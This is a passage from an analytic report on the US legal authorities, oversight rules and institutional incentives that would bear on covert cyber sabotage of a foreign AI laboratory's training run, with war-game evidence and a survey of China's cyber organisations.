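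To qualify, an operation must defend against attacks or malicious cyber activity, support military information work, or belong to a military plan that the president or defence secretary approved in anticipation of hostilities, "or as directed by the President or the Secretary". Those last words are very broad. A cautious lawyer might read them as covering only operations that are part of an approved military plan, but the president can approve the plan.

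Section 1632 applies to properly authorised operations, so permission must still come from the president or an official to whom he has delegated that power. A separate law requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Since the end of 2019, the factors that make an operation sensitive have included a medium or high chance of political retaliation, unwanted detection, or intelligence gain or loss.

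Section 1642 of the same Act covers Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If the president or defence secretary determines that one of them is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the United States in cyberspace, Cyber Command may receive permission to take proportional action abroad. The action must aim to disrupt, defeat and deter those attacks.

### One request to sabotage a laboratory

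Suppose a private laboratory in Shenzhen is three months from finishing a model that American analysts think could do most of its own research. The laboratory has never broken into anyone's network. The NSA has been reading its engineers' files for a year and can reach the machines that hold the saved copies of the unfinished model. A White House official asks for a plan to corrupt those copies so that the training run fails and the laboratory loses about four months.

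Doctrine gives this plan little support, because there is no malicious cyber activity in Shenzhen to disrupt. An official who wanted to call it "defend forward" would have to connect the laboratory with hacking. That would be easiest if the laboratory had built its model from weights stolen from an American company, much as happens in *AI 2027*, because the official could then describe the sabotage as a response to a hostile cyber operation.

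He could also argue that the finished model would be used for hacking. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the NSA have been expanding their own access to commercial models that can find vulnerabilities and automate parts of cyber operations, and Chinese hackers would presumably use a Chinese model in the same way. But this argument is too broad, because it would also make anyone who writes good general-purpose software a source of malicious cyber activity before anybody had misused it.

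Cyber Command probably couldn't proceed under a standing delegation. Well-defined authorities usually specify the kind of target, and the ones officials have discussed in public concern hackers, election interference and terrorists. The plan also isn't especially time-sensitive, with three months to go.

The plan would meet one requirement of section 1642 but not another. The president could already determine that China is conducting a continuing campaign against American infrastructure, since American officials accuse it of one. But the action must also stop or deter that campaign. Ruining a training run wouldn't stop Chinese intrusions, and it wouldn't deter them either, because the sabotage is meant to go unnoticed.

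The president could instead order the sabotage directly as a military operation. His lawyers would say that it defends the United States against a future danger, and under section 1632 he wouldn't need to issue a finding. A critic could reply that Congress meant the section for defence against attacks, and that wrecking a civilian company's work in peacetime isn't a traditional military activity in any ordinary sense. The critic seems right about what most members thought they were voting for, but not necessarily about the text they passed. Courts would be unlikely to decide the question, because the operation would be secret and the foreign company it targets wouldn't know about it. If anyone stopped the plan on legal grounds, it would probably be the government's own lawyers.

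A covert action finding is the legal authority that best fits the plan. The statute covers activities meant to influence economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role, as this plan would. It doesn't require the target to have attacked anyone, and Stuxnet, which presidents reportedly approved, hit a programme that posed a future danger. A new finding might not be necessary. Zach Dorfman and colleagues at Yahoo News reported in July 2020 that Trump had signed one in 2018 giving the CIA more freedom to conduct disruptive cyber operations against several countries, including China, without asking the White House each time. It is not publicly known whether that finding is still in force or would cover an AI laboratory.

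The military and intelligence routes differ in who hears about the plan and when. Under a finding, at least a few members of Congress normally learn of it beforehand and can object in private. Under the military route, the armed services committees may not hear until two days afterwards. A president who expected objections would therefore have some reason to give the job to Cyber Command, even if the CIA's route were legally safer. Either way, much the same people might carry out the operation, because the NSA holds the access and its director also commands Cyber Command.

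Under international law, the legality of sabotage depends more on its effects than on who carries it out. Ney said in the same 2020 speech that the Pentagon's lawyers saw no settled rule making every cyber operation on another state's territory illegal. On that view, corrupting some files could be lawful, since it kills nobody and breaks no equipment. Overheating the chips until they fail would be closer to a use of force, and blacking out part of Shenzhen would be closer still. France and some other states take a stricter view of sovereignty than the United States does, and China would be unlikely to accept the American view after an attack on its best laboratory.

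The plan also becomes harder if the laboratory rents its chips abroad. The checkpoints could be in a building in Malaysia owned by an American firm. Sabotage would then damage that firm's property in a country with which the United States has no dispute. American officials faced a milder version of this problem in 2016, when Cyber Command wanted to delete Islamic State's files from servers in several countries, including Germany. They argued for weeks about which governments to warn.

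### What changed in 2026

The second Trump administration wants to use offensive cyber operations more often. An industry document that Nextgov/FCW described in December 2025 gave the aim as "preemptive erosion" of adversaries' hacking capacity, which would mostly be preventive in the sense used here. The White House published its national strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), in March. In it, the government promises to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks" and to erode their capabilities.

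These are still plans for dealing with hackers. The strategy also includes a promise to counter the spread of "authoritarian technologies that monitor and repress citizens", which could describe some Chinese AI. But countering their spread most naturally means competing with Chinese exports, so the promise would be a weak basis for sabotaging a laboratory in China.

*Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, finds much of the new strategy's offensive language consistent with persistent engagement. On this reading, the United States would use cyber operations to create or exploit an advantage, rather than to change an opponent's behaviour through threats. That would suit preventive sabotage very well, but it is an institute's reading of a short public document, not an operational order. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts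 that Cyber Command can support a war and step up separate disruption campaigns at the same time. U.S. Cyber Command reports that it has realigned its forces to match the strategy, and the work it describes includes helping Southern Command against drug cartels.

In August a presidential memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), allowed vetted American firms to spy on foreign cybercriminals and disrupt their systems on the government's behalf. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve every operation in writing, and they can require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million. They may not approve anything likely to cause death or serious injury or to amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum's definition of a "cyber effects operation" closely follows the wording of Obama's PPD-20.

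Under the memorandum, a target can be any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against an American person or company, unless the group is an institutional part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Read literally, these rules could include a private Chinese laboratory that stole an American firm's model weights. That would be a strange use of a programme whose stated purpose is to fight fraud and other crime against Americans, and the operating procedures must include a check that targets really are criminal groups. The Shenzhen laboratory in the example has stolen nothing, so the memorandum doesn't cover it. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judges that the memorandum lacks details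 that will determine whether the effort succeeds.

The Pentagon's own cyber strategy, its first since 2023, was due in early September, according to Defense One's sources. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports a speech on 22 September by Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary in charge of cyber policy, but doesn't mention that the strategy had come out. Officials' earlier statements are therefore the best guide to its contents.

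Their previews support different conclusions. Defense One expected the strategy to make cyber operations part of routine military planning, with planners considering a tool for disrupting an enemy's communications alongside an airstrike. Officials cited recent operations in Venezuela and Iran as models. This supports the view that cyber attacks mainly accompany armed force, though the Venezuelan case is disputed. Trump attributed power cuts during the capture of Nicolás Maduro to a cyber attack, but experts told CyberScoop that the visible physical attacks could explain the outages.

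However, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Sutton telling Congress that the United States "must gain strategic advantage below the level of armed conflict". Her September speech was mostly about demand for cyber operations exceeding supply, but in it she described them as something leaders can try before using physical force. She also said that the military now uses cyber "not just to counter other malicious cyber actors". Her view of cyber operations therefore extends beyond defend forward. But she named no technology programme as a target, and a speech by an assistant secretary does not delegate authority.

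### The Technology Support Office

According to the Vietnamese news site VietTimes, Politico reported on 22 October 2026 that the Pentagon had set up a Technology Support Office to disrupt foreign technology that might threaten American military superiority. The office's reported purpose is much closer to preventive sabotage than anything in the published strategies. *Agenția despre care Pentagonul nu vorbește*, a retelling of the article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, says that Politico's reporters spoke to 12 current and former officials, all anonymous. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April* adds that the reporters also drew on internal records.

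In this account, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, signed a memorandum on 14 April that created the office and put it under the Pentagon's under-secretary for intelligence and security. The office took over two secret programmes that had done similar work on a smaller scale since 2023. Its engineers, special operations personnel and intelligence officers build hacking tools for particular targets, look for ways to interfere with supply chains, and plan deceptions that would lead an adversary to install faulty parts in its own weapons. Officials told Politico that the aim was to gain time by slowing the development of foreign capabilities. One former official estimated that the related contracts could exceed $1.5 billion, a figure the Pentagon hasn't confirmed.

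A preventive saboteur wants to gain time. The office's reported targets are weapons programmes and the technology they depend on, which is narrower than AI in general. But some of Politico's sources justified the office partly by adversaries' use of AI, and TechRadar's *The Pentagon has a covert tech sabotage agency* lists malicious uses of AI among the threats it might counter. An office that can put a faulty component into a missile's electronics could probably also find a way to sabotage a data centre.

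The office has no legal authority to run clandestine operations. It hands its tools and plans to military and intelligence organisations, which use them under their own authorities and approval procedures. For the Shenzhen plan, it might write the program that corrupts the checkpoints, but the White House would still have to choose between a military order and a finding. Ready-made tools do make it easier to decide to use them, because a president who already has a tested plan has one less reason to wait.

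If the account is right, oversight is thin. IBTimes UK reports that only a few congressional staff appear to have been briefed. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that some of Politico's sources feared the administration had kept quiet to avoid scrutiny of programmes that could harm civilians or strain relations with countries with which the United States is not at war, such as China.

Jacob Bliss, the Pentagon's deputy press secretary, called the claims "simply not true" and said the sources were either badly misinformed or deliberately misleading. In secondhand accounts of his denial, he doesn't say which claims are wrong. A dozen sources, internal records and an exact date for the founding memorandum make it likely that the office exists, but they are much weaker evidence that it has sabotaged anything.

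Politico also reported that Cyber Command and Special Operations Command objected while Feinberg's team was setting up the office, because they were worried about their budgets. Cyber Command's objection is at odds with its supposed eagerness for sabotage, unless it wanted the money to do the work itself.

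## Whether cyber commands lean toward action

The leaders of Cyber Command want a bigger force and a larger role in American wars, but there is little public evidence that they press presidents to strike first. In the few cases where the internal arguments are publicly known, the pressure came mostly from defence secretaries and commanders in the field.

### The theory of offensive bias

Barry Posen, Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera, three American political scientists, argued in the 1980s that armed forces tend to prefer attack to defence for reasons of their own. Much of their evidence came from Europe before the First World War. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, but armies across Europe planned to attack. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, quotes some of the strange reasoning behind those plans. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied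 supreme commander, imagined 2,000 men attacking 1,000. If everyone fired once a minute, the attackers would be ahead by 1,000 bullets a minute. With guns that fired ten times as fast they would be ahead by 10,000, so Foch concluded that better guns helped the attacker. (His sum leaves out that the defenders would be in a trench.)

Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, explains armies' preference for attack by what they stood to gain from it. French politicians wanted shorter conscription. Since people generally thought short-service conscripts were fit only for defence, an offensive doctrine gave the army an argument for keeping men in uniform longer. Attack also reduced uncertainty, because an attacker can work through a plan while a defender has to improvise, and it gave generals more autonomy. The German general staff treated its war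 plan as its own business, and when Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow learned that the plan involved invading neutral Belgium, he deferred to the soldiers at once.

Snyder adds that officers, whose training teaches them to expect war, are biased toward preventive action in particular and are inclined to fight a rival before it grows stronger. Scott Sagan has the same worry about countries that have recently acquired nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* he recommends that the United States encourage lasting civilian control of those countries' armed forces, so that military biases are less likely to lead to preventive war.

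This theory can be taken too far. In *Militarism*, Van Evera (2001) rejects the old idea that soldiers like war. By his own rough count, Israeli officers were more eager for war than Israeli civilians in 1967, but German generals were more cautious than the Nazi leadership in the 1930s, and American officers have been no more hawkish than American civilians since 1945. He thinks soldiers want civilians "to buy force, not to use it". The danger is that soldiers exaggerate threats and the benefits of moving first to get the money, and civilians may end up believing them. In the late 1950s, US Air Force intelligence estimated a larger "missile gap" with the Soviet Union than Army and Navy intelligence did, and a larger gap justified a larger Air Force budget. A cyber command that wanted money could use a Chinese lead in AI in a similar way.

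In *Civil-Military Relations and Strategy* (2001), Jon Kimminau, an Air Force officer, analysed the language that American officers and civilians used about strategy between 1995 and 2000. Officers favoured the offensive more than civilians did when discussing how to act, but less when discussing whether to act. On this evidence, a president's civilian advisers might be keener than the generals to sabotage a laboratory, while the generals would favour a more ambitious plan. But Cyber Command didn't exist when Kimminau collected his data.

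In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen compared how well these organisational interests and the balance of power explained military doctrine in France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He concluded that civilians tend to step in when a foreign threat frightens them. Britain's air force, for example, wanted bombers, and civilians made it buy more of the fighters that later won the Battle of Britain. A government frightened enough of a rival's AI to consider sabotage would probably also watch the people planning it closely.

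### How the theory fits a cyber command

Budgets and prestige matter to Cyber Command as they do to any military organisation. In the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the current commander told senators that he controls nearly $4 billion of Pentagon money and that his teams are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". *What Is a Cyber Warrior* (2021), a history of American military cyber expertise, describes how specialists fought to be seen as warfighters rather than support staff and to have careers that could lead to the highest commands.

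Covert sabotage brings a cyber command little prestige, however. If a training run in Shenzhen fails and nobody suspects sabotage, the commander can't claim credit in public. He could tell a few members of Congress in a closed session, but he couldn't use it to impress recruits or the other services. A commander who wanted recognition would do better to help with a raid or an air campaign.

One of Van Evera's arguments also applies less well here. He thinks officers push for growth partly because only the military will buy their skills, so their careers depend on its size. But a good hacker can leave for a security firm or a technology company. One reason to stay is that few private employers can lawfully let hackers break into foreign governments' networks.

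The best evidence for the theory concerns autonomy. In April 2018, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Cyber Command published a vision of "persistent action" to maintain superiority. Later that year, the Pentagon adopted the "defend forward" strategy and Trump loosened the approval rules. The command's leaders had asked for a more active role and got it, but they may have met little resistance, since Trump's White House wanted looser rules too.

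Their definition of the mission also leaves little room for inactivity. A tank battalion can do its job by training all year, but a force whose purpose is continuous contact with adversaries has to keep operating against them. General Paul Nakasone wrote in *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations* that the command's original mission was to maintain American superiority by limiting competitors' development of capabilities. He meant hacking capabilities, but a planner could easily extend the idea to AI. Two writers in Lawfare, an American national security law site, worry that persistent engagement might be tolerable as a way to reach a balance but much less so once either side seeks dominance. The belief that attackers have the advantage online also encourages action. Smythe's *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* describes this belief as a growing consensus among American military leaders, and disputes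 it.

The risk of losing access changes the theory more than any other feature of cyber operations. Operators who have spent a year getting into a laboratory's network may lose that access at any time, so they have a reason to argue for using it soon. The German army did not face this pressure, because its divisions would still be there the following year.

The strength of this reason depends on how much the access is worth to spies. Suppose that sabotage would do damage worth D but end the access, that another month of reading the laboratory's files is worth I, and that the chance of losing the access by the end of the month is q. Sabotage today yields D, while waiting a month and then attacking yields I + (1 − q)D on average, so attacking now is better only if qD is greater than I. With a 10 per cent monthly chance of losing the access, the damage would have to be worth more than ten times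 a month's intelligence. This assumes that the damage would be worth as much next month as today, which is wrong if the laboratory is about to finish. Cyber Command and the NSA, which share a base at Fort Meade, Maryland, would probably put different values on I.

### What holds a command back

The United States lost a source of intelligence in 2008, before Cyber Command existed, when military hackers dismantled a jihadist web forum. According to a 2010 Washington Post report by Ellen Nakashima, the CIA and Saudi intelligence had set up the forum to watch extremists. Commanders in Iraq wanted it shut down because they thought it was helping people attack their troops, and the CIA objected but was overruled. The operation also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, and a counterterrorism official told the Post that the extremists moved to other sites.

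The officer who runs both Cyber Command and the NSA has to weigh such losses himself. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of both, said at an April 2025 hearing that having one leader for both helps the command to act while protecting intelligence sources and methods (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025).

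But he also credited it with speed, and Rudd says it lets him make decisions "at the speed of war". A shared commander can quickly settle a dispute that two separate agencies might take to the White House. Whether the arrangement discourages sabotage or makes it easier therefore depends on whether the commander thinks more like an intelligence officer or a soldier. Auburn University's *McCrary Institute releases paper encouraging a thoughtful strategy for more offensive cyber* (2026) lists the arrangement's future among the decisions before the administration, along with proposals for a separate Cyber Force. If the roles were split, the head of Cyber Command would have less reason to protect the NSA's sources, but the head of the NSA could object more forcefully.

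The people who built US Cyber Command also brought cautious habits. Many came from signals intelligence, where the aim is to go unnoticed, and the command began under Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces and treats its weapons as a last resort.

Skilled operators are scarce. Hartman said that the command's teams had just reached 80 per cent of their intended numbers, with 70 per cent trained, for the first time. The command had filled little more than half of its civilian posts, mainly because Congress had authorised many of them only recently. Getting into a well-defended laboratory and staying there could occupy some of the best people for months, and a commander who agreed to it would have to take them off other work.

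Other agencies can object as well. *Liberating Cyber Offense* (2016), an article in an Air Force journal, complains that one partner's objection could shut down the whole process, even after long and detailed planning. Trump's 2018 memorandum was meant to fix this, and Hartman told the senators that it had increased the command's ability to carry out operations tenfold. Lawyers and agencies therefore probably hold back routine operations much less than they did ten years ago, though an attack on a Chinese laboratory would not be routine.

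### Who proposed, who resisted and who decided

In March 2011, as the United States prepared to bomb Libya's air defences, officials considered using a cyber attack to blind the radars first. Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker reported the debate in the New York Times that October but didn't identify who had proposed the attack. Administration officials and some military officers resisted. They feared setting an example for Russia and China, doubted that an attack could be ready in time, and couldn't agree on whether the president would have to inform Congress. Officials dropped the idea before it reached the senior political levels of the White House, and the air force and navy used bombs and missiles instead. General Carter Ham, who ran the campaign, said he had never asked for a capability and been refused, which suggests he hadn't pressed for this one.

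In the 2016 campaign against Islamic State, Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, pressed Cyber Command to do more. It set up a task force whose operators spent months inside the group's media network. That November they deleted files and locked the group's administrators out of their accounts. The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had wanted to warn none of the countries hosting the network, while the CIA, the FBI and the State Department feared losing those countries' cooperation. The White House approved the operation after officials agreed to notify some of the countries.

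In a 2017 account of the war, Carter wrote that he was "largely disappointed" in the command's effectiveness, and that when it did produce something useful, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use. A civilian was therefore demanding action that the command struggled to deliver. But once the operation was ready, the command's leaders sided with him against the other agencies.

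The June 2019 operation against Iran is closer to the sabotage a worried president might want. Pentagon officials proposed it after attacks on two oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman, the Washington Post reported, and the command had been preparing it for weeks or longer. On 20 June Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that about 150 deaths would be disproportionate, but he let the cyber attack proceed. In August Julian Barnes reported in the New York Times that the attack had wiped a database Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on tankers. Some officials doubted afterwards that the result was worth the lost intelligence and access.

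So a president chose a cyber attack when he thought bombing would kill too many people, and Iran didn't visibly escalate in reply. But he was responding to attacks that had already happened. The plan was also ready because his officials had wanted to protect shipping, and it isn't public whether the idea came from the command or from the civilians above it.

In all the more recent cases, cyber operations accompanied armed force. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) describes how the command helped the bombers that attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Using NSA intelligence, its operators hit a single point on a connected military network, such as a router or server, which was easier than breaking into the fortified sites themselves. This helped stop Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at the aircraft. Soon after the strikes,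 a former official told DefenseScoop (2025) that the command had most likely supplied something like a "cyber escort package".

During the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026, Cyber Command disrupted air-defence radar and handheld radios, officials told The Record. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that it had helped to "create a pathway" for the commandos' helicopters. Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reports that he listed the command among the "first movers" when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, from the Royal United Services Institute, notes that in Caine's account the cyber work continued throughout the first 57 hours. The command was among the first to act in a war that the president had already ordered.

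Officials haven't said who proposed the cyber part of these three operations or whether anyone resisted it. The president ordered each operation as a whole, and cyber attacks were one part of the plan. Some of the initiative evidently came from Caine. Brigadier General Ryan Messer, who helps direct global operations on Caine's staff, told senators that they had created a cell to build cyber and similar effects into every operation, and that "we've now pulled cyber operators to the forefront". Hartman, who seemed pleased with the change, said that planners now treat a cyber capability like a physical weapon rather than "sprinkling cyber on".

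Erica Lonergan, whose earlier work emphasises the limits of cyber operations, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were ideal cases for using such operations to support conventional forces. She would not draw conclusions from those cases about a conflict with China.

These cases suggest that the command mostly supports other commanders, which fits the view that serious cyber attacks accompany open force. But officials talk about successful raids and keep quiet about covert sabotage, as they did with Stuxnet, so the public record would look much the same if the command had spent those years secretly damaging foreign laboratories.

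### What players did in war games

War games partly get around this secrecy because researchers can watch people decide. Jacquelyn Schneider, then at the US Naval War College, studied six strategic games that the college held between 2011 and 2016. Each put 150 to 200 American government experts and senior leaders into an international crisis and let them use any instrument of national power, from diplomacy to nuclear weapons. The adversary, the players and the intensity of the crisis varied between games.

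Schneider reports in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* that in five of the six games, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyber attack or even a cyber-enabled information operation. Many feared escalation, and some said that a cyber attack could "lead to nuclear war". No American team retaliated for the adversary's large cyber attacks, even though the organisers told the teams who was responsible and some of the attacks had effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons.

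Schneider offers several possible reasons. Americans may feel especially vulnerable to cyber attack and have plenty of other ways to hurt an opponent. Strategic Command's early influence may have led people to think of cyber weapons as something like nuclear ones. Or attacks on computers may arouse less anger than a bombing would. She says the games can't settle which explanation is right.

In the sixth game, the leader of the American team followed an "escalate to dominate" strategy, launching early cyber attacks on domestic and military targets and then a large conventional offensive. Schneider concludes that a leader's appetite for risk matters a great deal, and she expected less restraint from the Trump administration than from Obama's. One leader was enough to change the result, which fits poorly with the theory of offensive bias because that theory attributes the bias to the organisation.

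The five games in which players showed restraint are moderate evidence against sabotage as a first step. The players were in open crises heading toward war, where a cyber attack might look like the start of the fighting. A president who wants to secretly slow a laboratory in peacetime faces a different choice. The games also ended before the "defend forward" strategy, and officials who have since seen cyber attacks on Iran pass without disaster may be less nervous.

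In a later game by the same lead researcher, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players managed a crisis in which some teams had a cyber exploit against the other side's nuclear command systems and some knew that their own systems were vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in an exploit was more dangerous, because it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. This is some evidence that governments are tempted to use tools they already have, even if nobody in the cyber command argues for using them.

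### Pushing or being pulled

Rudd told the House Armed Services Committee that Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 per cent more than in 2024, and that he expected more in 2026. These figures are limited evidence of an eager command because, as Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) notes, he didn't elaborate on them.

The command defends Pentagon networks, supports other commands and sends teams abroad to look for intruders on allies' systems with the allies' permission. The total of 8,000 missions may include all of this work. There were just over two dozen visits to allies, known as hunt-forward missions, in 2025, or about 0.3 per cent of the total. If protecting a Pentagon network for a week counts as a mission, most of the 8,000 could be defensive. The total is therefore consistent with either a doubling or a fall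 in the number of attacks.

Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, has said that demand for cyber operations far exceeds supply, which is better evidence that the pressure to act comes from others. Otto reports that she was describing a gap between what commanders ask for and what the force can deliver. A command with more requests than it can fill doesn't need to look for work. But an official who wanted a larger budget might say the same thing, and Sutton called building more capabilities her single priority. Van Evera cites a 1971 study which found that the American military had asked for 25 to 35 per cent more than the president and Congress thought adequate in every year since the Second World War.

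At the April 2025 hearing, the pressure to act clearly came from a politician. Senator Angus King complained that the United States had never made its attackers face consequences, and urged Hartman to support stronger retaliation. Hartman agreed that the country needed better capabilities, but said that some Chinese activity would continue whatever the United States did. He added that observing the intruders gave his side some advantage, which is how an intelligence officer would see it. When senators asked about obstacles and what else they should know, he talked about reserve forces, hiring freezes and late budgets, and didn't ask for more freedom to attack.

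That fits Van Evera's view that soldiers want civilians to buy force more than to use it. But this was only one hearing, and Hartman had reasons to be careful. He was speaking in public, and Trump had just dismissed his predecessor, General Timothy Haugh. He may have been bolder in the closed session.

Records of who proposes operations and who rejects them would be better evidence. If most operations begin as requests from regional commanders or the White House, the command is responding to demand. If its own planners write most of the proposals, and civilians turn many of them down, it is pushing for action. A breakdown of those 8,000 missions would also help, because growth in operations that Cyber Command starts itself would be stronger evidence of a push than growth in support for other commands. So would a record of how the shared commander decides when NSA analysts object that an attack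 would lose them a source.

The timing of operations is also evidence. If they jumped as soon as Trump loosened the rules in 2018, the command probably had plans waiting. If they rose mainly with elections, wars and attacks on shipping, events and political leaders were driving the increase. Hartman's tenfold figure can't be used to tell which happened, because he was describing the ability to carry out operations and gave no yearly count. Separating the NSA from Cyber Command would be a clearer test. If proposals for disruption then rose sharply, with no change in the threats or the president, the shared commander had probably been holding them back.

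Most of those who usually request cyberattacks would have little reason to request one on an AI laboratory. A commander in the Pacific needs Chinese radars to fail on the first night of a war, but doesn't need a training run to fail in peacetime. The request would almost have to come from the White House, or from an office with a mandate to slow foreign technology, like the one Politico described. Cyber Command would probably be willing to prepare the attack, but its leaders would have less to gain from arguing for it, because it would tie up scarce operators and use up a good source for a success they couldn't talk about.

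## How China organises cyber operations and what it might do

China would probably steal from an American AI laboratory before it tried to sabotage one. Its military hackers prepare mainly for a war over Taiwan. Civilian spies and contractors do much of its other hacking, and they deal in stolen information. But theft would be much less appealing if China lacked the chips to run what it stole, or if its leaders thought they had only weeks left to stop the United States.

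### The Cyberspace Force

Until 2015, two departments of the General Staff did most of the hacking for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Third Department spied on foreign communications and computers, and the Fourth was responsible for electronic warfare and cyber attack. In December 2015 Xi Jinping combined them and the military's space units in a new Strategic Support Force. *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) estimates that it may have had 200,000 to 250,000 people, more than the armed forces of almost any NATO country.

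The PLA's cyber spies and attackers share a headquarters. In the United States, the NSA and Cyber Command share a leader but work under different laws. A Chinese commander who wanted to use a spy's access for sabotage would have fewer people to persuade than an American one, at least inside the military.

Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024. Its hackers became the Cyberspace Force, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body, chaired by Xi, that commands the armed forces. A new Information Support Force runs the military's communications networks, but outsiders disagree about which force defends them. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China’s Military Reform*, thinks the Information Support Force does, while the Cyberspace Force handles attack. *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation*, from the Takshashila Institution,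 an Indian think tank, says the Cyberspace Force protects them.

They also disagree about why Xi broke up a force he had praised eight years earlier. According to China Brief's *Planned Obsolescence*, the PLA probably designed it as a temporary home for space and cyber units that weren't yet ready to stand alone. Wuthnow doubts this because the PLA had never set up a major headquarters as a stopgap. He thinks the force had become an extra layer of management that made it harder for Xi to see what sensitive programmes were doing. Its leaders may, for example, have failed to tell him enough about the spy balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. CSIS's *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight* adds that the Pentagon suspected problems with the force's leadership, probably including corruption.

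Whatever the reason, Xi now commands the hackers more directly, so a colonel is less likely to be able to start sabotaging American companies on his own initiative.

China Brief expects the Cyberspace Force to spy, to attack, and to prepare for battle by getting into enemy systems. Wuthnow connects the reform with "system destruction warfare", the PLA's idea that a side will probably win if it keeps its own systems working while destroying the enemy's. Chinese planners want to control information from the start of a war against Taiwan and the United States. The regional commander responsible for Taiwan has no cyber units of his own, so he would have to get them from the centre. All of this concerns war, which fits the view that states save serious cyber attacks for use alongside armed force, and offers little support for the idea that the PLA plans to slow down foreign research in peacetime.

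The Defence Ministry publicly describes the force as entirely defensive. Its spokesman, Wu Qian, said developing cyber forces would strengthen the country's "cyber border defenses" and help it repel intrusions. Outsiders can learn very little from this, since American officials also describe their "defend forward" strategy as defence.

### The Ministry of State Security and its contractors

The Ministry of State Security, founded in 1983, is China's main civilian spy agency. It does roughly the work of the CIA and also catches foreign spies, as the FBI does. It belongs to the government rather than the armed forces, so the Central Military Commission doesn't command it. Provincial branches run many of its operations. In March 2024, for example, American prosecutors said the Hubei branch had set up a front company in Wuhan for a hacking group that security firms call APT31.

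The Ministry of State Security became more important after 2015. In September that year, Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would not hack American companies to steal their commercial secrets. The PLA did less commercial spying while it was reorganising, and security researchers then saw hackers linked to the ministry take over much of the work.

In February 2024 somebody posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor, on GitHub. i-Soon's customers included the Ministry of State Security, the police and the PLA. The files included contracts, sales brochures and chat logs in which staff complained about their pay. The Washington Post found references to 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data and 459 gigabytes of road maps from Taiwan, which an invading army could use.

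A year later, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. They said the company's fee was between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes a ministry gave it a target. At other times it stole data first and then looked for buyers, selling or trying to sell the data to at least 43 state security and police bureaus.

This business gives contractors a strong reason to steal without waiting for orders. A contractor who steals an AI laboratory's training code can offer copies to several bureaus. But sabotage of a training run is much harder to sell, because the customer would have to want it beforehand and then confirm that the contractor had caused it.

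I-Soon was a fairly small company that did mostly routine spying, so it may not be typical of the contractors China would use against a frontier laboratory. A contractor could also sell its access to a network to someone who wanted to sabotage it. Chinese rules make such access easier to gain. Since September 2021, companies that learn of a security flaw in their own products have had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that these reports also reach the Ministry of State Security.

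### Whether anyone would push for sabotage

The theory of offensive bias assumes that officers can lobby for bigger budgets and more freedom, and that politicians sometimes give way. Chinese officers also have budgets to defend, but the PLA serves the Communist Party rather than the state, and a political commissar works beside each senior commander to enforce loyalty. In the last few years, officers who built independent followings have been in considerable danger.

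*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom Xi has officially purged since 2022, and 65 more who are missing or possibly purged. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the department that plans joint operations. Party leaders expelled both men from the party and the armed forces on 21 September, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

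The Central Military Commission shrank from seven members in 2023 to two in 2026, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Corruption in the People's Liberation Army*. The two are Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who has spent much of his time on military discipline. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that the party promoted Zhang to the Politburo on 29 October. Neil Thomas, who studies Chinese politics, calculated that only 74 per cent of members attended that week's party meeting, the lowest rate since Mao's time.

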